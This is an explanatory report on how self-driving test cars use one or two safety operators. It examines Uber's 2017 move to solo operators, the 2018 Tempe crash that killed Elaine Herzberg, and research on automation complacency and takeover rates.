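# One-person and two-person safety crews in self-driving test vehicles

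## Why self-driving test cars carry safety operators

A safety operator is a trained employee who rides in a self-driving car while its developer tests it on public roads, and who takes control when the software makes a mistake. Otherwise, the automated driving system (ADS), a combination of hardware and software, steers, brakes and accelerates the car. The employee behind the wheel is the driver-seat operator, whom companies and newspapers usually call a safety driver. Some companies use only a driver-seat operator. Others add a second operator in the other front seat to follow the ADS on a screen, record events and sometimes watch the road.

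Companies now routinely test self-driving cars on public roads. In California, companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles on public roads in the year to November 2025, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). That total covers permits for testing both with and without a person at the wheel.

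### Why the testing happens on public roads

Developers of an automated driving system (ADS) expect it to fail. They drive a version, find out what it gets wrong, revise it and drive it again. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, described this cycle in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), its report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. The agency noted that every new product goes through something similar. However, an ADS goes through part of the cycle in ordinary traffic, among people who never agreed to take part.

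Simulators and closed tracks contain only the situations that somebody thought to include, while public streets also present situations that nobody planned for. The ADS in the car that crashed in Tempe, which belonged to the ride-hailing company Uber, could detect pedestrians but did not account for the possibility that one might cross outside a crosswalk. Uber's operators knew about this hazard. The company's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times before the crash, and operators told the NTSB that they occasionally encountered people crossing in the middle of the block.

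Regulations can also require a safety operator. Under rules California adopted in April 2026, a manufacturer must first test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to deploy its cars (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). For light vehicles, each testing phase requires at least 50,000 miles.

According to the NTSB's analysis, the danger of an unfinished ADS depends on redundancy, meaning whether a second safeguard can catch a failure that the first one misses. Uber had removed some of its own redundancy, which left it heavily dependent on the operator. It switched off the converted Volvo's factory-installed automatic emergency braking during testing to avoid possible radar interference. Uber also designed its ADS to wait one second when it detected an emergency that called for hard braking, partly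 in case the alarm was false and partly so that the operator could take control.

### What a takeover asks of a person

A takeover is when a human resumes control from the ADS. Companies also call this a "disengagement" or "intervention". The operator has to notice the hazard, judge that the car will not handle it, and brake or steer. Uber tried to shorten the last step by having operators keep their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, but the first two steps are harder to shorten.

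When someone steps into the road, a safety operator has to judge whether the car is about to brake by itself, a judgement that ordinary driving doesn't require. A car travelling at 45 miles an hour covers 66 feet in each second the operator spends deciding. The NTSB estimated that in the Tempe crash, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to detect the pedestrian and start to respond.

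Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety Drivers' Lived Experiences*, interviewed 26 safety drivers from eight companies in China about how they decide when to take over. Some had worked with systems that alert the driver to take over in situations the system cannot handle. More advanced systems move to a safe state without an alert, for instance by pulling over, and otherwise the driver has to step in unprompted. With both kinds, drivers had to predict the car's behaviour, which they learned to do mostly by trial and error. One said it took about a year to get to know the car. Software updates then made part of that knowledge out of date, and engineers often gave only a rough description of what had changed.

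The operator's employer may also want the takeover to come late. Engineers study takeovers to find defects, but they can't see what the car would have done if the operator steps in at the first sign of trouble. One driver told Chu and colleagues that the company wanted its drivers to be less quick to intervene for this reason. Another driver's manager insisted that drivers take over promptly and never test the car's limits. Most of the drivers said they ignored such guidance in an emergency, and 21 of the 26 preferred to take control in a risky situation even if the software might be right. But an operator has to notice the danger first, and one driver pointed out that some situations develop too fast for anyone to change the outcome.

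### Automation complacency

Noticing a problem is the step that suffers most when the automation works well. People who have seen an automated system work reliably monitor it less well, which is called automation complacency. The NTSB reviewed research that had found it in simulated industrial plants, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. Complacency is worse in complex tasks than in simple ones, and people are worse at detecting failures in a system that rarely fails. The NTSB concluded that humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures.

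The second of those findings is a problem for developers, because the purpose of testing is to make failures rare. California has required companies to report their takeovers every year since 2014, and the average distance between takeovers varies widely. In 2018 Apple's test cars averaged 1.1 miles between takeovers, General Motors' Cruise 5,205 miles and Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project, 11,154 miles, according to Axios' *By the numbers* (2019). *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, a summary of the same state data by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, gives 2025 figures of 646 miles for Nuro, 19,234 for Waymo and 60,682 for Amazon's Zoox.

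If a test car averages 25 miles an hour, Apple's 2018 rate means the operator would have had to act about every two and a half minutes, which is tiring but leaves little time for attention to wander. At Waymo's rate for that year, an operator working eight-hour shifts would have gone about 56 shifts between takeovers. At the 2025 Zoox rate, the gap is around 300 shifts, more than a working year. Since many takeovers are precautionary, failures that would have hurt someone are even further apart.

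These figures are unsuitable for ranking companies. The California DMV warns that it did not design the reports for that purpose, and Axios called them poor tools for it. Companies test on different roads and, as the Chinese interviews show, give their operators different instructions about when to step in, so the figures reflect the instructions as well as the software. That matters less here because, whatever the cause, some operators have to act several times an hour and others only a few times a year, and the second group has a harder time staying alert.

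A recent experiment shows the effect on a small scale. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), 45 people drove the same simulated city commute five times over about two weeks. The car steered and braked for itself, but they had to keep watching. The automation worked flawlessly for 22 of them. The other 23 reached five limits on every drive, where the system alerted them to take over and then switched off. Near the end of the fifth drive, the automation failed for both groups without warning. It did not respond to a speed limit sign and a construction barrier ahead, and the display still showed it as active. An attentive driver had nearly six seconds to respond.

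Drivers who had only seen the system work flawlessly reacted later than those used to taking over. Eight of the 22 came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, and two of them hit the barrier. In the other group, four of the 23 came that close and one collided. This happened even though a camera tracked the drivers' eyes and warned them whenever they looked away for more than five seconds. Nkusi and colleagues infer that as systems improve and drivers encounter the systems' limits less often, the rare failures that remain are more likely to become dangerous.

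The study's participants were mostly young men in a simulator, and the two groups took part months apart in formally separate studies, so something other than the announced limits may explain part of the difference. They were also ordinary drivers, without a test operator's training or a job at stake. Still, other research has found a similar pattern. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) followed 29 people on real roads for four weeks with a Volvo system that steers and keeps its distance from the car ahead. In two of the three groups, the odds of distraction or hands-free driving with the system on were higher in the second two weeks than in the first. The third group had little room to get worse because its drivers were distracted more than 30% of the time throughout, according to *Drivers quickly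 learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety.

A fright seems to make people more watchful only briefly. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, put 40 people in a simulated car that could drive itself on a motorway while they watched videos, and made it swerve hard into the next lane for about 20 seconds at a time. The participants looked up at once. As soon as the swerving stopped, they went back to monitoring as little as before, and their trust in the system recovered fully within the drive. Together with the Nkusi result, this suggests that people stay watchful only if the system keeps failing, which a good ADS no longer does often enough.

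Safety operators may miss hazards even when they are watching the road, because hazards are rare. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, analysed experiments in which people whose only task was to spot hazards watched dashboard-camera clips lasting a third of a second. They reported whether each clip showed a hazard that called for immediate action. People missed a larger share of the hazards when hazards appeared in 4% of the clips than when they appeared in half. Even for the hazards that other drivers had rated most dangerous, the miss rate at least doubled. The effect was weaker when participants got no feedback on their answers, and they had only a very short look at each scene.

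The best evidence on the other side comes from Chu and colleagues' interviews with 26 working safety drivers. Of these, 24 said that supervising the car took much more attention than driving it, and a few said their focus sharpened the longer they drove. This may be partly because they worked on busy city streets, usually for no more than an hour at a stretch, and knew they could be injured or lose their jobs if the car crashed. The interviewers also acknowledged that drivers might not want to admit to lapses.

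In CityLab's *Self-Driving Uber Investigation Reveals Handoff Problem* (2018), former Uber operators described shifts of eight to ten hours on repetitive loops with few breaks. One of them, Ian Bennett, said it was hard to stay fully vigilant after months in which nothing went badly wrong, even though Uber's cars were not very reliable. Gonzalez's *Uber's Autonomous Cars Struggled Before Arizona Crash, Report Says* recounts a March 2018 New York Times report, based on company documents, that the cars were struggling to reach a target of 13 miles per intervention. At 25 miles an hour, that target means a takeover about every half hour. But the interventions were probably not spread evenly along the route. An operator who has driven one loop many times knows where the car tends to have trouble and can come to trust it everywhere else.

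### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. Her phone was streaming a video for the whole trip, and she looked down towards it for nearly a third of that time.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the ADS, because her phone distracted her visually throughout the trip. It named these contributing factors:

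- Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risk, its ineffective oversight of operators, and its lack of adequate mechanisms for dealing with their automation complacency, all of which the NTSB traced to an inadequate safety culture;
- Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs;
- the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

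The NTSB interpreted the operator's long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. Streaming a video throughout a test drive also looks like plain rule-breaking, and the agency itself described one long look at the phone as deliberate. The two readings can both be true, because people seldom watch videos while driving when they believe they have to watch the road. The NTSB does not decide legal liability. The criminal case against Vasquez ended in 2023 with a guilty plea to endangerment.

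About five months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second operator in its cars. A second operator might compensate for a first who stops watching, but has the same reasons to relax, because both see the car perform well. This report examines what a second operator adds and under what conditions.

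## How two operators divide the work in a test car

Until autumn 2017, Uber required two operators in a test car whenever the ADS was driving. It called the driver-seat operator the "pilot" and the second operator the "co-pilot" or "event tagger", and it trained its staff for both jobs. Safety operators at other companies typically worked in pairs too, according to Axios' *Regulating the humans behind the wheels of autonomous vehicles* (2018).

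### A two-person drive at Uber

A shift included a briefing on the latest tests and software changes, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, a supporting document from the investigation of the Tempe crash. The crew then took the car to its route, which in Tempe was usually an 11.2-mile loop that operators drove repeatedly with the ADS on.

The pilot watched the road and everything the car did, with hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake. If the car ran a red light, strayed into another lane, left its route or did anything else unsafe, the pilot had to take over.

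The co-pilot followed the car's path on a laptop and tagged events, marking moments in the drive with a note so that engineers could review what the ADS did. Co-pilots tagged unexpected actions by the ADS and unusual events in the street. The NTSB lists four other duties: identifying abnormal driving, calling out road signs, helping to navigate and talking to the operations base. After the shift, operators reviewed it with a supervisor for 10 to 15 minutes.

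After the crash, an Uber spokeswoman told CityLab (2018) that the co-pilot had been there strictly to take notes, and that keeping the car safe had always been the job of the person behind the wheel. Two former operators disagreed. One, Ryan Kelley, said co-pilots watched the sidewalks for people who might dart into traffic.

Uber had dismissed both men, which gives them a motive to criticise it, but the NTSB's list of duties fits their description better than it fits Uber's, because someone who is only taking notes has no need to read out road signs. But the list does not include watching for pedestrians or warning the pilot about them, so co-pilots who did this may have been following common sense rather than instructions. The NTSB regarded the second operator as a layer of redundancy, someone who could detect a hazard and act to prevent a crash, and whose presence reminded the pilot of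 the job. Uber made this a formal duty only when it resumed testing after the crash.

### Call-outs

A call-out is a short spoken statement of what one crew member sees or intends, which the other confirms or disputes. Wired's *'I'm the Operator'* (2022) describes the call-out routine that Uber's crews ideally followed. The pilot named things as they came into view, such as a cyclist ahead, a pedestrian on the left or a stop sign. The co-pilot looked for each one on the laptop and said "check" if the ADS had detected it. If something went wrong, the pilot could take control while the co-pilot wrote up the problem for the company to review.

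Suppose the pilot names a cyclist and the co-pilot's laptop shows an empty lane. The car has not done anything wrong yet, and a pilot working alone would have no reason to expect a mistake. Once the co-pilot says that the cyclist is not on the screen, the pilot knows that the car may not slow down and can get ready to brake. The co-pilot can give this warning only by comparing the display with the street, because a cyclist the ADS has missed does not appear on the display.

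Having the pilot say aloud what they see also lets the co-pilot hear whether the pilot is paying attention. A pilot who has to name cyclists has to look for them, and a long silence on a busy street is a sign that something is wrong. But a busy street has more people, vehicles and signs than anyone can name aloud, so the pilot has to choose and may leave out the one that matters. The routine is also tiring to keep up for hours.

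The NTSB lists calling out road signs among the co-pilot's duties, so Uber's crews may have used call-outs in both directions. The direction affects which errors the crew catches. *Inside the Cab of an Autonomous Truck* (Park, 2020) describes crews at TuSimple, a developer of self-driving trucks, and at Waymo's truck division. Most of these crews' call-outs started with something on the screen. A TuSimple technician in the right seat might say "left corner pocket", meaning a vehicle was at the truck's left rear corner, and the driver would check the mirror and confirm it.

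Call-outs from the screen help the driver catch objects that the ADS has put in the wrong place or that don't exist. They help less when the ADS has missed an object, because the technician has nothing to read out and the driver has to notice the omission. TuSimple made its drivers responsible for checking that the real surroundings matched the display, but noticing an omission is harder than confirming a call-out.

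Crews at Aurora, another developer, also called out information from the screen. In a subtitled video report on VoiceTube, an Aurora co-pilot warns the driver of a false positive on the left, meaning the ADS has detected something that isn't there. He then tells her that the car will try to change lanes. Aurora's *We Do Self-Driving Cars*, a slide presentation from about 2018, assigns co-pilots to alert the driver to misbehaviour that the car's displays and sounds might not indicate.

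A driver who knows what the car is about to do has more time to decide whether to allow it, but the warning must be calm enough to be useful. At TuSimple in 2017, the engineers in the right seat could see the truck's planned lane changes on their screens, and they would often shout them at the driver over and over. In FreightWaves' *'That guy was nuts!'*, Chuck Price, the company's chief product officer, said this had alarmed the drivers so much that TuSimple gave the task to an automated voice, which announces coming lane changes, new speed limits and clear intersections. The voice can only announce what the ADS has detected or plans to do, so it can't warn the driver about an object the ADS has missed.

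### Watching the road, keeping the log and keeping the driver alert

Besides checking the ADS, a second operator can watch the road, take over the logging, discourage the driver from using a phone and make the shift less boring.

A person reading a laptop screen is not looking for pedestrians, and Park describes the technician in a truck as "head-down" throughout. Templeton (2018), however, wrote in *Uber reported to have made an error tuning perception system* that the second person usually works as a "software operator" who watches the system's diagnostics, but not all the time. A second operator who alternates between the road and the screen can miss a hazard while looking down and a software warning while looking up.

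A second operator who only sometimes watches the road could still be useful. Templeton gives the example of a car that misses something once every 100 miles and a safety driver who catches 999 of every 1,000 misses. One miss then gets past the driver every 100,000 miles, which Templeton says is about how often human drivers have a small collision. If a second person caught half of those misses, one would get past both people every 200,000 miles. The second person might well catch less than half, since darkness, glare and trust in the car affect everyone on board.

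A second operator's most dependable job is probably logging, because a note can usually wait a few seconds. Having the second operator do the logging also does the most to keep the driver's eyes on the road. TechRadar's *How GM Cruise trains the humans who operate its self-driving cars* reports that at General Motors' Cruise, the person in the passenger seat monitored and reported the data, while the driver gave feedback only by speaking and so never had to look away from the road. In Waymo's trucks, the technician flagged moments when the driver might have acted differently from the ADS. Engineers reviewed these moments overnight and discussed them with the drivers the next day.

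Having the same person log events and watch the road as a second observer is a problem because the events worth logging are often dangerous. Just after a takeover, when the second operator has the most to type, the car may be in an awkward position and the driver is busy handling it.

A second operator can discourage phone use just by being someone who would object to it or report it. Two former Uber operators told Wired that they would never have taken photos in their test cars with a second person there. Adam Caplinger took one at a red light on the first day he worked alone, and reported himself. The car's video then showed that he had gone on typing on the phone as the car drove, which he did not remember doing. Flavio Beltran photographed a plane's contrail in early 2018 as an operator in another test car passed and looked at him. Uber fired both operators.

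They had an interest in blaming company policy. But Caplinger had turned himself in, and he still didn't know how much he had used the phone. A colleague in the next seat could have told him. A colleague who doesn't mind phone use, or who is also looking at a phone, would not deter it. Posters near the drivers' lounge at Uber's Tempe base banned phones specifically "in the left seat".

A second operator also gives the driver someone to talk to. Kelley told CityLab that an operator working alone could listen to music or sit in silence. He and the other former operator CityLab interviewed said co-pilots had kept the driver stimulated. Talking helps most when it is about the road, as call-outs are. Other conversation may keep a tired driver awake but distract them from traffic, and two people who have repeated the same loop for months will run out of things to say about the route.

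A pair can also swap seats. Axios found that companies usually limited time at the wheel to about two hours and that the two operators changed places frequently. Argo AI, the company developing Ford's system, advertised for an *Autonomous Vehicle System Test Specialist* to work in both seats. At the time of the crash, Uber's rules recommended a rest every two and a half hours and required a break after four and a half hours of sustained driving. Swapping lets the driver change tasks while the test continues, whereas an operator working alone has to stop the car to get any relief.

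### Speaking up without a brake

A second operator who spots a hazard needs a way to slow the car. Driving instructors often have their own brake pedal, but published descriptions of two-person crews at Uber, Ford, Toyota, Cruise and Aurora do not mention one for the second seat. A company could have fitted one without publicising it.

The Uber car that crashed had a knob on the centre console, near the tablet, that switched off the ADS. Someone in the passenger seat could presumably have reached it, but switching off the ADS returns control to the pilot, who would still have to brake or steer. Aurora's slides describe an emergency disconnect that restored the car's electronics to their factory configuration. It was also meant to keep the software from interfering with a person driving manually.

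Developers have provided a stop button in the passenger seat when nobody was behind the wheel. Pony.ai's chief executive told The Japan Times (2021) that the company was testing cars in California with a safety operator in the passenger seat and a red button that could stop the car. Tesla also put safety monitors in the passenger seat when it launched its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, according to The Irish Times' *Why driverless vehicles just can't quit humans* (2025). These operators worked alone, so their cars show that a passenger-seat stop button is feasible but not how it would work alongside a driver.

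In the trucks that Park describes, the second person could act only by speaking. Either crew member could say "disengage", and the driver would then take manual control. Price, a pilot, borrowed some of TuSimple's rules from aviation, where one pilot flies while the other watches and speaks up. The person in the right seat could make recommendations, but the driver made every decision. Price argued that this made the truck safer because there was no confusion about who was in command.

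There is a good case for letting only the driver brake. If both people could, one might stop the truck just as the other was steering around an obstacle, with traffic close behind. But a spoken warning takes time. At 65 miles an hour, a truck travels about 95 feet in the second it might take to say a few words, before the driver has begun to react. The second operator also has to say where the danger is, because the driver may have been looking elsewhere. Speaking up therefore works best for problems that develop over several seconds, such as a bad lane change that the second operator can see coming on the screen, and worst for sudden ones, such as someone stepping out in front of the car.

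### How many companies used two operators in 2018

In the week of the Tempe crash, reporters for Jalopnik's *Almost Everyone Uses Two People For Testing Autonomous Cars Except Uber* contacted all 52 companies that held permits to test self-driving cars in California and asked about their policies for safety operators. Only some replied. Jalopnik did not say how many, but it gave these answers:

- Ford and Argo AI used two people. The one in the driver's seat monitored the road ahead, and the passenger monitored the ADS through a laptop.
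- Toyota used a driver and an operator who watched a display of what the car detected. The company said that the two were "in constant verbal communication".
- Nissan used a safety driver and a test engineer, who sat in the passenger seat or the back and monitored and operated the system.
- Waymo used one driver when the car had validated hardware and software. It used two for new hardware or software, new cities and new types of road.

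Jalopnik concluded that most companies used two people, which is probably right, since Axios described the same arrangement as typical later that year. But a company that sent its operators out alone had an obvious reason not to answer reporters that week, so the evidence doesn't fully support "almost everyone". TechRadar wrote that every company except Uber required two, which overlooks Waymo. Aurora continued to use two operators after the crash. Its chief executive, Urmson (2019), wrote in *Putting Safety into Practice* that the company always had two in its cars.

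Waymo had allowed single drivers since 2015, six years into its project and after a million miles of testing. Under its rule, the second operator rides where the ADS is most likely to make mistakes and where there is the most to record. Templeton, by contrast, said most teams use two people partly because it is hard to stay diligent in a car that seldom makes mistakes, which implies that an operator needs a partner more as the software improves.

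Whether better software justifies removing the second operator depends on how quickly attention declines. The number of errors that cause harm depends on how many the car makes and what share the operator misses. Suppose new software makes a tenth as many errors as the old version, and a lone operator, now less alert, misses 5% of them where a pair missed 1%. Half as many errors go uncaught as before, and the company can defend sending one person. If the lone operator misses 20%, twice as many go uncaught as before.

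## Uber's change from two operators to one in 2017

Uber combined the two operators' jobs into one over September and October 2017, according to the NTSB. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator in the Tempe crash, joined Uber that June and began her training as an event tagger. She started working alone on October 25, a little under five months before the crash. CityLab reported in March 2018 that "many" of Uber's operators now worked alone, so a few cars may have kept a second person. In November, Uber also stopped carrying passengers in its test cars, so an operator working alone was usually the only person in the car.

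### From a laptop to a tablet

The second operator had followed the car's path on a laptop and typed notes. Uber replaced the laptop with a tablet in the middle of the dashboard, mounted over the Volvo's own screen. The operator could use it to tag an odd action by the ADS, a fault with the equipment inside the car, or something notable outside, such as a stopped school bus. While the car was moving, the tablet displayed its route and movement and accepted only tags that took one or two touches.

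After an operator took over, the tablet showed two icons for 10 seconds. "Critical" was for potentially hazardous situations, and "Autonomy" was for all others, usually odd behavior by the ADS. Uber told operators to press one if possible, then pull over or finish the route before reporting the takeover to a supervisor.

Tagging became quicker because each tag contained less. A co-pilot could write a sentence about an event soon after it happened, while a lone operator pressed an icon and had to remember the rest, perhaps until the end of the loop. Engineers could fill in much of the missing detail from the car's logs, but probably not the operator's reasons. For example, if an operator braked because someone on the sidewalk looked about to step out, and the person then stayed put, the log would show no apparent reason for the braking.

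### The merged job

By the time of the crash, according to the NTSB, a lone operator had to watch the road and the ADS, keep hands and foot hovering over the controls, tag unusual events on the tablet, and take over in an emergency. With two operators, the one in the driver's seat had done all of this except the tagging. Call-outs ended because there was no second operator to answer them.

The tagging took the operator's eyes off the road. At 45 miles an hour, Uber's top testing speed at the time, a car travels 132 feet during a two-second glance at the tablet. The Volvo needs about 75 feet to stop from that speed, based on how hard Tempe police calculated it could brake at the crash site. If the operator is watching when someone steps into the road and takes one second to react, the car travels about 140 feet before it stops. If the operator looks down for two seconds just as the person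 steps out, that distance grows to about 270 feet.

Operators probably didn't have to glance at the tablet very often. About 19 minutes before the crash, the ADS alerted Vasquez that it was switching itself off. She took control three seconds later, tagged the takeover on the tablet, and had the ADS driving again 10 seconds after taking over. She did not touch the tablet again. One tag in 19 minutes is a light load that would hardly make the job unsafe by itself.

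More seriously, nobody else was there when the operator looked down, whether at the tablet or at something else. The NTSB accepted that the tablet had made the work simpler, but criticised Uber for removing the second operator, which it concluded had increased the demands on the remaining operator and reduced safety redundancy.

Former operators described a stricter rule about the tablet than the NTSB did. CityLab interviewed three of them and reported in May 2018 that operators working alone had to stop the car before touching the tablet. The NTSB said that Uber told operators to tag an event as soon as they safely could, and that the job required them to look away from the road, "even if infrequently".

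Both accounts may be accurate. The two operators CityLab named had worked in Pittsburgh, while the NTSB was investigating a crash in Tempe, and Uber did not apply all its policies the same way at every site. Trainers may also have taught a stricter rule than the software enforced. The NTSB is the better source on what the tablet allowed because it had the tablet's data.

A ban on touching the screen would not have kept operators from looking at it. Ryan Kelley, one of the Pittsburgh operators, told CityLab that he liked to look at the display to see whether the car had noticed what he had and was going to stop. A co-pilot used to make this check for the driver during call-outs. It was still useful to an operator working alone, who now had to look away from the road to make it.

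### Why Uber made the change

Uber and its employees gave several explanations:

- Uber told the NTSB that it was an operational decision that let the company run more test vehicles, and that the tablet had made tagging simple enough for one person to do both jobs.
- An Uber spokeswoman told CityLab that, after testing, the company felt it could write the second person's notes from the logs once a car was back at base. She called the change a carefully considered step towards higher levels of autonomy.
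- Uber told Wired that cost was not a factor.
- Some employees told Wired they had heard that the technology was improving. Others had heard that Uber wanted to spread its labour costs over more miles.

Uber's statement that it wasn't trying to cut spending and its employees' view that it was stretching labour costs could both be true. Suppose a test site has 1,000 operator-hours a week. It can run 500 hours of tests with two people in each car, or 1,000 hours with one. Switching to one operator would halve the labour cost of each mile while leaving the wage bill the same.

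The wages were also small compared with the rest of the budget. Wired reports that operators earned about $20 to $24 an hour and that Uber was boasting of 84,000 test miles a week by late 2017. At an average of 25 miles an hour, that is 3,360 hours of driving a week. Paying a second operator for those hours would have cost $67,000 to $81,000 a week, or roughly $4 million a year, before benefits and paid time outside the car. The self-driving unit was spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year, which makes Uber's denial about cost fairly believable.

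Increasing mileage is a more convincing motive. Employees recalled leaders telling operators throughout 2017 to "crush miles". Jonathan Barentine, who oversaw operator training in Tempe, called the targets "purposely outrageous". Uber's cars had driven a million miles by September 2017 and two million by December. Kelley told CityLab that operators had no formal mileage goals but that some managers pressed him to cover more distance and skip breaks. Uber said operators could rest for 10 to 15 minutes whenever they needed to.

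Uber's self-driving unit had reasons to hurry. Uber had planned to open a self-driving car service in Arizona by December 2018, according to *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018). The unit also had to convince Dara Khosrowshahi, who became Uber's chief executive in 2017. Jalopnik's *Uber's Autonomous Test Cars Lagged Behind Competitors Before The Arizona Crash* reports that he had considered shutting the project down.

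The value of the additional miles is less clear. Much of the driving repeated the same few loops, and a former Uber analyst who reviewed incidents from the road told Wired he was baffled by how many loops the company ran. Repeated trips on a loop are less likely than the first to turn up a situation that engineers haven't seen, though they can still help engineers check that new software hasn't broken something that used to work.

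Uber does not seem to have been short of operators in Tempe either. At the time of the crash, it had 40 test cars, 254 operators and 16 supervisors there. The operators worked in ten teams with overlapping shifts. The schedule published by the NTSB shows four teams on duty at 8 p.m. on a Wednesday and three on a Sunday evening. If the teams were about the same size, Uber had roughly 100 operators for its 40 cars on the Wednesday shift and about 76 on the Sunday shift, which is almost enough for two in every car.

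This is a rough estimate. Some of those operators would have been on a break, in a briefing or off sick, though some of the cars would have been out of service too. Uber may have been staffing the site for a larger fleet that had not yet arrived, which would fit what it told the NTSB. Still, it seems Uber could have kept two people in most of its Tempe cars in the evenings.

In the testing it described to CityLab, Uber checked whether it could do without the second operator's notes. Its spokeswoman did not mention testing whether operators watched the road as well alone as in pairs. Uber thought of the second operator as a note-taker, so it may not have seen a need for that test.

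The self-driving unit also had no dedicated safety manager who might have asked for such a test. The NTSB found that the head of operations had those duties, despite having no background in safety management. The same person was therefore responsible for running the test programme and for judging whether a change that increased its mileage was safe.

### How often the cars needed help

The best argument for Uber's decision is that other companies also used solo operators, including Waymo since 2015. But Barentine told Wired that developers typically do this only with more mature versions of the software, partly because those versions need fewer takeovers.

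Uber's software was not mature by that standard. In one week of March 2017, when its cars still carried two people, operators in Arizona took over about every 0.67 miles on one route and every 1.3 miles on another, according to BuzzFeed News' *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help*. At 25 miles an hour, a lone operator who had to tag each takeover would have had to look at a screen every minute and a half to three minutes.

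A year later, Uber's cars had improved but were still far behind Waymo's. Uber was struggling to reach its target of 13 miles per intervention in Arizona, while Waymo's cars had averaged nearly 5,600 miles per intervention in California the year before, according to *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* (Wakabayashi, 2018).

The gap between the companies exists partly because they counted interventions differently. BuzzFeed News pointed out that Google's report to California on its 2016 testing left out thousands of disengagements that Google considered routine. Uber also objected that miles per intervention does not measure the overall safety of its testing. The objection is correct, since a cautious operator intervenes more often and so lowers the figure.

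Accounts from inside Uber differed on how often its cars needed human help. One manager put it at once every one to three miles in March 2018. A former operator told CityLab that on the Tempe loop where the crash happened, an hour or two could pass without a takeover, which at 25 miles an hour is 25 to 50 miles. The two may have been counting different things or describing different routes. If both were right, some of Uber's solo operators were taking over every few minutes while others had almost nothing to do.

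Uber's software also changed so often that operators got a briefing on it at each shift. Many of Uber's drives would probably have needed a second person under Waymo's rule of sending two people out with new software.

### Phone use and spot checks

Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its ban on using phones. It confirmed the violations with video from the cars' inward-facing cameras. Uber retrained nine of the operators and fired the other nine, although its disciplinary policy prescribed dismissal for using a phone while operating a test car. An Uber spokesperson told CityLab that the company had fired roughly a dozen operators for phone use, a figure that may cover a longer period.

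This count can't show whether working alone made phone use more common. The 11 months include about half a year in which Uber's operators worked in pairs, and the NTSB gives only a total for the whole period. Uber also hired hundreds of operators in Arizona during 2017 and drove more miles each month, so violations would probably have risen even if nobody's habits had changed.

The number of violations that Uber caught also depended on how often it checked the video. Uber told the NTSB that spot checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. It kept records only when a check found a violation, so the total number of checks is unknown and nobody can work out what share of operators were using their phones.

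Moving to one operator also removed the person most likely to report a violation. Suppose that 10 operators a month use a phone while working in pairs, and their colleagues report 2 of them. After the change, 20 a month use a phone, but the only witnesses are people in passing cars, and Uber hears about 1. The company's records would show that violations had halved when they had actually doubled.

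Adam Caplinger and Flavio Beltran, both dismissed operators, said they would not have taken photos with a colleague in the car. But two people's accounts of what they would have done can't establish how large the deterrent effect was.

With no colleague in the car, checks by managers mattered more, but Barentine had the impression that regular checks, ride-alongs and improvement plans for weak performers were becoming less common at Tempe. Supervisors told the NTSB that they rarely reviewed the videos. Vasquez's supervisor told investigators that he had never reviewed a recording of her at work. Another supervisor told Wired that Uber did not check operators in real time either, because it did not want them to feel spied on.

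Tempe had about 16 operators for each supervisor, so a supervisor could have watched ten minutes of video of each operator every week in less than three hours. These checks could easily have missed someone who used a phone once a week, but they would have had a good chance of catching anyone who used one for much of every shift.

### Warnings before the crash

Barentine had to retrain operators in a hurry to handle the cars alone. He told Wired that the change worried him, especially with so many more miles to drive, and that all his colleagues in training were "very uneasy". According to Morris, the New York Times reported that Uber made the change despite some employees' safety concerns. But Barentine spoke years after the crash, and people tend to remember their doubts better once something has gone wrong.

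On March 13, 2018, five days before the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg, Robbie Miller emailed an 890-word warning to Eric Meyhofer, the head of Uber's self-driving unit, and six other executives and lawyers. Miller was a manager who worked on Uber's self-driving trucks and had previously worked on Google's self-driving cars. The Information, a technology news site, made the email public that December.

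Miller wrote that Uber's test cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of poor behaviour by the operator or the technology. They had been damaged nearly every other day in February and were hitting something about every 15,000 miles. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) reported that Miller also complained in the email that several operators seemed poorly vetted or trained and that repeated violations rarely led to dismissal. The estimate of a takeover every one to three miles also came from Miller, according to Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication.

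Uber's crash records suggest a less serious problem than Miller described. They list 37 crashes and incidents between September 2016 and March 2018, about two a month, not counting Herzberg's death. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. But the records cover only cars that were driving themselves. Miller blamed operators as well as the technology, and was probably also counting damage operators did while driving by hand and scrapes too small to appear in the records. The Information checked the email's claims with 15 former and five current Uber employees, according to Gizmodo Australia.

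Miller asked Uber to put two people in every car. According to the technology publisher Packt, the driver would concentrate on the road while the other person monitored the software and logged its mistakes. Uber had dropped a similar arrangement the previous autumn. Miller also wanted far fewer cars on the road and suspected that cutting the fleet by 85% would not slow development.

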